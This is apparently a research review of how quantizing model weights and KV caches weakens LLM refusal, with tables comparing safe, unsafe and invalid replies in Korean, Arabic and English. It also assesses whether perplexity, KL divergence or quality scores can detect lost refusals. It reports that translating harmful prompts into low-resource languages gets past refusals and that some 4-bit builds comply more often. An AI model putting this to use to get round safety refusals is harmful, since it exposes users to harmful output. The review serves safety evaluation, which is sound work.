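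Quantizing the KV cache saves much less memory than quantizing the weights to a similar bit width, unless the context is long. Llama-3.1-8B stores 128 KiB of keys and values per token at 16 bits, or 1 GiB for 8,192 tokens. Rounding that cache to 4 bits saves about 0.75 GiB, while a Q4_K_M file saves more than 10 GiB on the weights. For short conversations on a laptop, a 4-bit cache therefore risks weakening refusal while saving little memory. At 131,072 tokens, the 16-bit cache takes up 16 GiB, more than the original weights, so an operator has a much stronger reason to compress it.

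Someone short of memory may well quantize both the weights and the KV cache. Xu and colleagues kept the weights at 16 bits, and Li and colleagues didn't quantize the cache, so their results don't show whether the two errors add up, cancel or make each other worse.

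## Does refusal hold up equally well in languages other than English?

Refusal probably holds up less well in other languages at 4 bits, although the evidence comes mainly from one comparison of three models. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, every 4-bit version lost more safe replies in Korean and Arabic than in English. On one of the models, however, the lost replies were mostly replaced by nonsense rather than harmful answers.

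### Why other languages might lose more

Developers do most of their safety training in English, so refusals may be weaker in other languages even before quantization. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites a test in which harmful prompts translated into low-resource languages (those with little training text) got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time. In high-resource languages, the rate stayed below 15%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, but newer work on 12 Indic languages, also cited in the review, found the same pattern.

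Researchers disagree about why refusal is weaker outside English. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that a refusal direction taken from one language also works in others, but that models often separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) argues that only one of the 14 languages in that study, Yoruba, was truly low-resource. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), which covers Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Twi, describes a model that understood a harmful request but still failed to refuse it. Either fault could narrow the margin by which a model refuses, making it easier for rounding errors from quantization to overturn the refusal.

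Calibration data could add to the problem, because GPTQ and AWQ are normally calibrated on English text. If an input channel has an average squared activation of 0.1 on English text and 4 on Korean text, a rounding error in that channel's weights adds 40 times as much squared error to the layer's output on Korean text. A method calibrated only on English would still quantize the channel based on the English value.

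### Korean and Arabic compared with English

Al Hakim and colleagues used MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in each language. They ran each request three times with different seeds and used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to label the replies safe, unsafe or invalid (nonsensical or off-topic). The table gives the original model's share of safe replies, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets, and each quantized build's change in percentage points. AWQ and GPTQ are the 4-bit builds, and the other three are 8-bit.

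| Model and language | Original | FP8 | LLM.int8() | SmoothQuant | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, English | 92.9% (1.5) | −0.5 | +0.2 | failed | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 50.9% (1.8) | −2.4 | −1.1 | failed | −5.6 | −7.0 |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 57.1% (4.3) | +0.5 | +1.7 | failed | −1.2 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3% (3.3) | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.6 | −4.6 |
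| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2% (6.4) | −0.6 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −5.6 | −8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9% (1.3) | −1.5 | −3.6 | −5.4 | −7.2 | −16.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, English | 87.1% (3.0) | −0.4 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3% (0.6) | −0.3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1.1 | −6.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4% (1.0) | −2.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 | −3.8 | −9.1 |

Averaged over the three models, GPTQ lost 7.4 points in Korean, 9.0 in Arabic and 1.4 in English. AWQ lost 4.1 points in both Korean and Arabic, and 0.4 in English. At 8 bits, six of the eight working builds did worse in Korean than in English, and six did worse in Arabic than in English, but never by more than 4.3 points.

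Several of these differences are no larger than the spread between runs. Llama's 5.6-point loss in Korean with AWQ is smaller than the original model's standard deviation of 6.4 points, and both of Gemma's 4-bit losses in Arabic are well below its standard deviation of 4.3 points. Qwen's losses with GPTQ are much larger than its spread in both languages.

The published standard deviations also contain an error. Those for safe and unsafe replies are identical in every row, which can't always be right. For the original Llama in Arabic, both are 1.3 points, while the figure for invalid replies is 5.9. The three shares add up to almost 100%, so the invalid share can't vary by more than the other two combined. If the true figure for safe replies were about 4.6 points, GPTQ's 16.5-point loss would still be clear, but AWQ's 7.2-point loss might not be.

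Gemma's share of safe replies in Korean was already near 50%, so random noise would barely have changed it. The share fell by 5.6 to 7.0 points, which suggests that rounding pushed the replies in one direction.

### Harmful replies or nonsense?

A lost safe reply may have become either harmful or invalid. The next table separates the two for the 4-bit builds.

| Model and language | Unsafe: original | AWQ | GPTQ | Invalid: original | AWQ | GPTQ |
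|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, Korean | 40.8% | 45.0% | 46.6% | 7.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemma-7B, Arabic | 30.3% | 31.4% | 28.9% | 12.4% | 11.7% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 26.3% | 22.4% | 20.5% | 58.1% | 67.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 21.4% | 11.1% | 15.2% | 46.0% | 63.8% | 68.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Korean | 10.5% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Arabic | 11.3% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 9.6% | 13.2% |

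Both Llama builds gave fewer harmful replies in Korean and Arabic than the original model did, because so many of their replies were invalid. Llama 3.1 officially supports eight languages, which don't include Korean or Arabic, and the original model already gave invalid replies to about half of the requests. These results reflect Llama's ability in the two languages more than its tendency to refuse.

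GPTQ raised the harmful share of Llama's intelligible replies from 63% to 75% in Korean and from 40% to 50% in Arabic, compared with 16% to 20% in English. AWQ raised it to 70% in Korean but lowered it to 31% in Arabic. These comparisons are rough because the requests that get an intelligible reply may differ between builds.

Gemma and Qwen give better evidence about refusal. Gemma's losses of safe replies in Korean were mostly new harmful replies (5.7 of the 7.0 points with GPTQ). Qwen's losses with GPTQ were split between harmful and invalid replies. Its harmful replies rose by about 3 points in each non-English language but only 0.2 in English. Across all three models, harmful replies rose more than in English in 7 of the 12 comparisons, so the non-English disadvantage is less consistent for harmful replies than for safe ones.

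Al Hakim and colleagues also tried to repair the AWQ builds by keeping the 60% of weights most important for safety and fairness at 16 bits. They chose the safety weights using AdvBench, which is in English. The repaired Llama gave safe replies to 66.1% of the Korean requests and 89.1% of the Arabic ones, compared with 15.2% and 31.9% for the original. Protecting weights from rounding should only bring a build closer to its original, so something else may have changed to make this one more than 50 points safer. At about 11 bits per weight, the repaired build also loses most of the memory savings of 4-bit storage.

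### Is the cause the script, the training data or the calibration text?

Earlier work found a similar pattern in general ability. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) tested four multilingual models from Cohere with 8 to 103 billion parameters. With 4-bit weights and one scale per column, the 103B model's scores fell by 0.7% in languages that use the Latin script and by 1.9% in Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Using a separate scale for each smaller group of weights reduced these losses to 0.4% and 0.7%.

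Script may not be the real cause, because the languages with non-Latin scripts also tended to have less text in mC4, a large multilingual collection, and the size of the loss was related to the amount of text. English lost less than the average of the other languages in six of eight builds, but with 4-bit group-wise quantization, the 103B model lost 2.0% in English and an average of 1.5% in the other languages.

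Marchisio and colleagues' best-known finding is the gap between automatic and human scores. With 4-bit group-wise quantization, the 103B model's automatic scores fell by 1.7% in Japanese and 0.3% in French, while human ratings fell by 16.0% and 16.6%. These percentages aren't on the same scale, because a human rating of −16% means that the quantized model won about 42% of direct comparisons with the original instead of the expected 50%. With 150 prompts, that is about two standard deviations from an even split, so the damage is plausible but its size is uncertain.

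The human ratings also don't support the pattern by script. On the harder prompts, the average loss was 10.6% for French and Spanish and 10.3% for Japanese and Korean, compared with 7.4% for English. On an easier set, English lost 10.0% and the other four languages lost an average of 4.1%.

Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, varied the calibration text while keeping its total length fixed. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B help separate the possible causes. The table, calculated from their figures, shows how much 4-bit rounding raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text.

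| Language | Plain rounding | GPTQ, English text | GPTQ, ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| French | 11% | 17% | 9% |
| Chinese | 16% | 29% | 13% |
| Swahili | 20% | 34% | 11% |
| Hausa | 42% | 73% | 30% |

Plain rounding uses no calibration text, yet it raised perplexity three times as much in Hausa as in English, so quantization harms some languages more regardless of the calibration text. Swahili and Hausa, which use the Latin script, were also harmed more than Chinese, so scarce training data is a more likely cause than script. Calibrating on English text made the damage worse in all four other languages, while using text in ten languages reduced it in all four without harming English.

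Matching the calibration text to the user's language doesn't always help. GPTQ did worse when calibrated on Swahili text than on English text in all ten languages tested, including Swahili. Chimoto and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of activations that the Swahili text produced. AWQ was much less sensitive to the choice of calibration text. Its average perplexity ranged from 14.5 to 15.0 across the calibration languages and mixtures, while GPTQ's ranged from 17.9 to 24.9.

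K-quants may depend even less on the language of the sample text. Borgersen and Goodwin (2025), in *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, made importance matrices for Llama 3.3 70B from English, Norwegian and Malayalam text. They tested 4-, 3- and 2-bit versions of the model on general questions in English and Norwegian, and found no significant difference between the matrices after correcting for multiple tests. The experiment shows that changing the importance matrix made little difference, but it doesn't show that rounding harms every language equally, as the title implies.

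The MultiJail results fit this difference between methods. Both methods used their usual English calibration text, and GPTQ lost more safe replies than AWQ in both Korean and Arabic on every model. But GPTQ also did slightly worse in English on all three, so calibration may explain only part of the gap.

### Translated prompts, judges and off-topic replies

Translation can change how harmful or how clear a request is. Borgersen and Goodwin give the example of a question about when "ku" last won a championship. The model correctly interpreted "ku" as a Kansas basketball team in English but failed to do so in Norwegian. A harmful request that depends on slang could also lose its meaning in translation, and the model's confused reply might then look safe. A poor translation distorts comparisons between languages more than comparisons between the original model and its quantized build, since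 those two receive the same prompt. It can still hide a change in refusal caused by quantization if neither version interprets the request correctly.

Counting nonsensical replies differently can reverse a result. Llama's AWQ build looks 10.3 points safer than the original in Arabic if these invalid replies count as safe, but 7.2 points less safe if they count as failures. Even with three labels, the boundary between safe and invalid is unclear, because the instructions to Gemini defined a reply as safe if it contained no unsafe content, which is true of most gibberish. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly argues that multilingual safety tests often confuse safety failures with basic grammatical failures.

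Judges may also make more mistakes outside English. If a judge mislabels a random 15% of safe replies and 15% of unsafe ones, a true shift of 10 points will appear as 7. Random mistakes like these make a loss look smaller, but mistakes that depend on how garbled the text is could make it look smaller or larger. Al Hakim and colleagues don't report a human check of Gemini's labels.

Agreement between two automatic judges isn't a reliable check either. Marchisio and colleagues used GPT-4 and a multilingual reward model to compare the 103B model's 4-bit replies with the original's. On easy Japanese prompts, both judges scored the 4-bit model 15.3% lower, but people scored it 2.6% higher. On harder Japanese prompts, GPT-4's scores were close to the human ratings, while the reward model's showed no loss. These judges rated quality rather than refusal, but judging refusal also requires understanding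 the language.

To test the calibration explanation directly, researchers could make two GPTQ builds of one model, one calibrated on English and the other on ten languages. They would give both builds and the original the same harmful and harmless requests in each language, and have native speakers label the replies. Chimoto and colleagues made suitable builds but measured only perplexity and task accuracy, while Al Hakim and colleagues measured safety but didn't vary the calibration text. Neither study tested k-quants or anything below 4 bits. Languages like Hausa would be the most useful to add, because rounding raised perplexity most in them and their safety training is probably weakest.

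## Can perplexity or KL divergence show which quantized copies are still safe?

Perplexity and KL divergence can expose a badly damaged build, but neither can show that a build in good condition still refuses harmful requests. People choosing between quantized files would like to use a single number to check both, because these metrics take little compute and require only a sample of ordinary text, with no harmful prompts and no judge. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) note in *Displacement Is Not Direction* that the community has published hundreds of GGUF files of one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and that running a full set of benchmarks on each would take a lot of compute.

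### How a tester computes them

Perplexity measures how well one model predicts a text. At each position, the program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. For a text of *T* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t)),

where p(x_t) is the probability of token *t* given all the tokens before it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.4 has a perplexity of 1/0.4 = 2.5. The tester computes the figure for the original and the build on the same text and compares them.

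KL divergence compares the two models' predictions directly. Both models read the same tokens, and at each position the program computes

KL = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)),

where p(v) is the original's probability for token *v*, q(v) is the build's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The program then averages over all positions. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions and positive otherwise.

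The llama.cpp tool *llama-perplexity* computes both perplexity and KL divergence. Nikolić and colleagues ran it on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in stretches of 512 tokens. KL divergence takes more storage because the tester has to save the original model's predictions first. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, these take up about 485 KB per position, so some testers save predictions for only the most probable tokens. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), the standard KL divergence function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, is least reliable for the builds closest to the original.

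Gains and losses in the probabilities of correct tokens can cancel in perplexity but not in KL divergence. Suppose the original model gives two correct tokens a probability of 0.4 each, and the quantized copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The product is 0.16 in both cases, so perplexity stays at 2.5 although the predictions have changed a lot. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, plotted the change in log-probability for each WikiText token under four quantization schemes and found that the changes looked like symmetric noise around the original's values. Perfectly symmetric noise of any size would leave perplexity unchanged. In practice, rounding usually raises perplexity somewhat, so the cancellation is only partial.

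### How an average hides a refusal

Suppose the first token of a reply decides whether a model refuses a harmful request. The original gives 85% probability to an opening that refuses, 10% to one that complies and 5% to everything else. The build gives them 30%, 65% and 5%. Under greedy decoding, the original refuses and the build complies. The divergence at that token is

0.85 ln(0.85/0.30) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.65) + 0 = 0.885 − 0.187 = 0.70.

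If the other 199 tokens in the sample have a divergence of 0.005 each, the average is (199 × 0.005 + 0.70)/200 = 0.0085, which would normally count as very good. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), six models kept their original accuracy on ordinary tasks while the divergence stayed below 0.01. Above that, they lost accuracy roughly in proportion to the divergence.

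A test on WikiText would miss the change and leave the 0.70 out of its average, because an encyclopedia contains no harmful requests followed by a model's reply. Perplexity on harmless text also misses such changes. Kaya's half-size rounding error raised the loss by only 0.005 nats per token but lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points.

Divergence seems to concentrate at tokens where a reply can change course. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compared 3-bit AWQ models with their originals on mathematics problems. The largest divergences came at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", and the smallest at mathematical and formatting tokens. The opening of a reply to a harmful request is a similar point, because the reply can turn toward refusal or compliance there, but the experiment didn't include refusals.

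### The early case against perplexity

In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) argued that developers relied too heavily on perplexity when they compressed models. The researchers pruned or quantized Llama-2 and Tülu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, then measured toxicity, social bias, dialect bias and truthfulness, but not refusal. Models quantized with LLM.int8(), GPTQ and AWQ mostly kept their scores, while heavily pruned models got worse, so the evidence for the warning comes more from pruning than from quantization.

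One of their results favours perplexity. Under the simplest pruning method, which removes the smallest weights, toxicity scores fell almost to zero while perplexity rose sharply. The model had stopped producing language, so the toxicity classifier detected nothing offensive. A tester who checked only toxicity would have rated the broken model the safest.

### Answers that change while accuracy stays flat

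Dutta and colleagues looked for damage that doesn't show up in average scores. They compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters and compared each answer with the original model's. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or wrong to right, which they call "flips".

Quantization turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these flips nearly cancel because models are less sure of their wrong answers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the top answer led the second by an average of 0.715 in probability when it was right and 0.493 when it was wrong. A 4-bit AWQ build changed 8.5% of the right answers and 14.9% of the wrong ones. If the original model had answered 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 40% of the changed wrong answers became right, the build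 would lose about 42 correct answers and gain about 30. Accuracy would fall by just over one percentage point, although about 7% of the answers had flipped.

KL divergence tracked these flips closely, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so Dutta and colleagues recommend reporting it. But a flip total counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show whether a model has moved towards compliance or refusal.

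KL figures are also hard to compare across models and texts. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models. For small divergences, the share of positions where the most probable token changes is roughly

flip rate ≈ κ √KL,

with κ between 0.13 and 0.57 depending on the model and the text. An average divergence of 0.01 could therefore mean that 1.3% of the top tokens changed, or 5.7%. Much of the variation comes from averaging over tokens before taking the square root.

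Felicio recommends total variation instead, which is half the sum of |p(v) − q(v)|. In the refusal example it is (0.55 + 0.55)/2 = 0.55. Averaged over a text, it came close to the flip rate without any fitted constant (the median ratio was 1.05). It still doesn't show whether a change favors refusal or compliance. Where the top two tokens were close, compression reduced the top token's lead about as often as it increased it. None of Felicio's text sets consisted of harmful requests, where a particular build might shift probabilities mostly in one direction.

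### KL divergence catches damaged builds but can't rank good ones

Nikolić and colleagues tested how well KL divergence predicts benchmark scores for 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. The benchmarks covered code, mathematics, knowledge, instruction following and tool use. The table shows the rank correlation between divergence and average score. A correlation of −1 would mean that versions with higher divergence always scored lower.

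| Builds | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| High divergence | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| Low divergence | 0.00 | −0.24 |

The relation disappears among the low-divergence builds, which are the ones people would normally choose between. This is partly because Nikolić and colleagues set the boundary for that group where the correlation stopped being significant. They found the same pattern among builds that kept at least 99% of the original's score, but those builds differ little, so there is not much to predict. Both groups were also small, with 16 to 22 builds per model. The result is a good reason not to automatically choose the file with the lowest divergence, though a weak relation could still exist.

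Their explanation applies directly to refusal. If a build changes the outcome on *V* of *N* prompts, and a fraction *f* of those changes goes in one direction, then

new rate = old rate + V(2f − 1)/N.

Among the low-divergence Qwen builds, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.94 with *V* but no significant correlation with *f*. A measure that tracks *V* can miss a shift towards harm. Kaya's 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had almost equal *V* in the prefill test, but only the Qwen build shifted towards harm.

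High values are more useful than low ones because they can identify broken copies. Kaya's failed GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B lost 9.3 nats per token, which multiplies perplexity by about 11,000 and is enough to reject the build without a refusal test. But a large rise doesn't prove that refusals are gone. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, a 3-bit cache raised Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity almost fivefold while the model kept nearly all its refusals.

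### Do quality scores do any better?

Kadadekar's audit tests a related shortcut, approving a build if its replies to ordinary prompts are still good. It measures quality with BERTScore, ROUGE-L (the longest sequence of words that a reply shares with a reference answer) and a coherence score that compares sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. None of these is perplexity or KL divergence, so the audit isn't direct evidence about either.

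Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways and correlated each pair across the builds of each model. Every pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. BERTScore and ROUGE-L each rose with refusal in three models and fell as refusal rose in the other three.

The split in signs is evidence against a strong relation between quality and safety that holds in every model, but it doesn't show that better quality goes with worse refusal in any of them. If quality and safety were unrelated, the correlation would have the same sign in all six models only 2 times in 64, so nearly every pairing would split by chance. Each correlation also rests on a handful of builds.

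The individual builds are stronger evidence. In nine of them, quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline while refusal fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth build narrowly missed the 2-point limit on quality loss.

| Build | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
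| Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Mistral-7B, AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The change of software may have affected both columns for the seven AWQ and GPTQ builds, and the keyword rule makes the Mistral figures doubtful. The last two rows are therefore the cleanest cases, and in them refusal fell by 12 to 14 points with no loss of quality. They show that a build can pass a quality check and still refuse less, but not that builds often pass after a 60-point collapse in refusal.

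### An index of refusal wording

Kadadekar also proposes the Refusal Template Stability Index, which uses the tendency of builds that lose refusals to word their remaining ones in more varied ways. The index measures how far a build's refusals have changed in four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the rate of distinct openings
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
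- the average length of a refusal

For each of four features, the program takes the size of the change from the baseline and rescales it to run from 0 to 1 across all builds. It then adds the four values, giving more weight to features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. Builds that score below 0.10 count as low risk.

This rule put 23 of the 45 quantized builds in the low-risk group and flagged the other 22 for a direct safety test. All ten dangerous builds were among the 22. The best single feature, the rate of distinct openings, flagged nine of the ten.

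The score of ten out of ten is weak evidence that the index would work elsewhere, because Kadadekar chose the features, weights and cutoff using the same 45 builds. The index still caught all ten when the weights were recalculated 45 times, each time leaving out the build to be scored. But the features and cutoff stayed the same, and other builds of the same model remained in the data. With only ten dangerous builds, even a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate of 72%. Kadadekar says anyone using the index on other software would have to recalibrate it.

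A much simpler rule, testing every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build, does equally well here. It flags 23 of the 45 builds and also catches all ten. This rule was also chosen after seeing the results, but its success shows that the perfect score proves little. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds fell outside the low-risk group, so the index may partly detect the change of software. The index also requires the build's replies to harmful requests, and a tester who already has those can count the refusals directly.

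### Can the original model reveal which texts are fragile?

Chang and colleagues found that different quantization methods tend to do badly on the same texts. They measured the damage to each text separately instead of averaging across texts. The error on each of 10,000 English web documents was the rise in average negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the factor by which perplexity rose. A typical pair of methods shared about 675 of their 1,000 worst documents, compared with 100 expected by chance. The agreement was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B, where the correlation between methods averaged 0.66, compared with 0.82 overall.

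Measurements of the original model can partly predict which inputs quantization will affect most. Documents with smaller activations in the last layer tended to have larger errors, with average correlations between −0.66 and −0.80 in the four models. Khan and Tiwari found something similar for decisions in their small model, Laya. When they ranked decisions by the original model's margin alone, changed decisions ranked above unchanged ones 72% to 99% of the time, depending on how they compressed the model.

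A tester could use such signals to build a short test from the harmful prompts whose refusals are most fragile. However, Chang and colleagues used web pages, so the same signal may not find fragile refusals. A rise in error on a request also doesn't show whether the model will comply or refuse.

### Would KL divergence on harmful prompts work better?

Measuring the divergence on harmful prompts would at least include the tokens that matter. Under greedy decoding, it could even rule out some changes. If the original gives its first choice a probability of p₁ and its second choice p₂, the smallest divergence that can bring the two level is

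p₁ ln(2p₁/(p₁ + p₂)) + p₂ ln(2p₂/(p₁ + p₂)).

If the original model gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 85% and 10%, any KL divergence below 0.34 at that token leaves the first choice in place. For probabilities of 50% and 45%, the limit is only 0.0013. A divergence of 0.0085 could not change the first choice in the first case but could reverse it in the second. No single threshold works for all prompts, so a tester would have to compare the divergence with the gap between the original model's top two probabilities on each one.

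How the tester averages would still matter. Nikolić and colleagues describe a version that ignores the prompt and scores only the tokens of the original model's reply. For refusals, this average would again obscure any difference at the first token. Qi and colleagues found that even a model without safety training usually continues to refuse once a reply has begun with an apology, so the two models would probably agree on most of the remaining tokens.

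The closest test of this idea used ordinary tasks rather than refusals. Nikolić and colleagues computed the reply-only divergence on a set of instructions. Among low-divergence builds, it predicted benchmark scores no better than the WikiText version did (correlations of −0.03 for Qwen and −0.21 for Devstral). When they measured it on each problem in a coding benchmark, it was only 8% to 22% higher on problems that a build failed than on those it passed. When only one of two builds solved a problem, it was the one with the lower divergence 42% to 49% of the time, slightly less often than chance.

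Refusal could be easier to predict than code performance, because a refusal depends heavily on its first few words, whereas a program can be written correctly in many ways, so a build can diverge from the original and still succeed. Kadadekar's test of first-token uncertainty didn't separate the dangerous builds from the others (p = 0.61). That result is discouraging but not decisive, because the test used entropy, which stays the same if the probabilities of refusing and complying are swapped. If the original gave 85% to refusing and 10% to complying, a build with those figures reversed would have the same entropy, even though the KL divergence between them would be 1.6.

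A signed measure, such as the log-odds of refusing over complying, would work better than perplexity or KL divergence because it shows the direction of the change. In the earlier example, the log-odds fall from ln(0.85/0.10) = 2.1 in the original model to ln(0.30/0.65) = −0.8 in the quantized copy, a shift of 2.9 towards compliance. The tester would have to decide which openings count as refusals, which is awkward when "I can't" and "I can" share a first word. The check would need only one pass through each model per prompt and no judge, so it could screen many quantized copies quickly. The tester would still have to read or label full replies to find out whether a changed opening led to a harmful answer.
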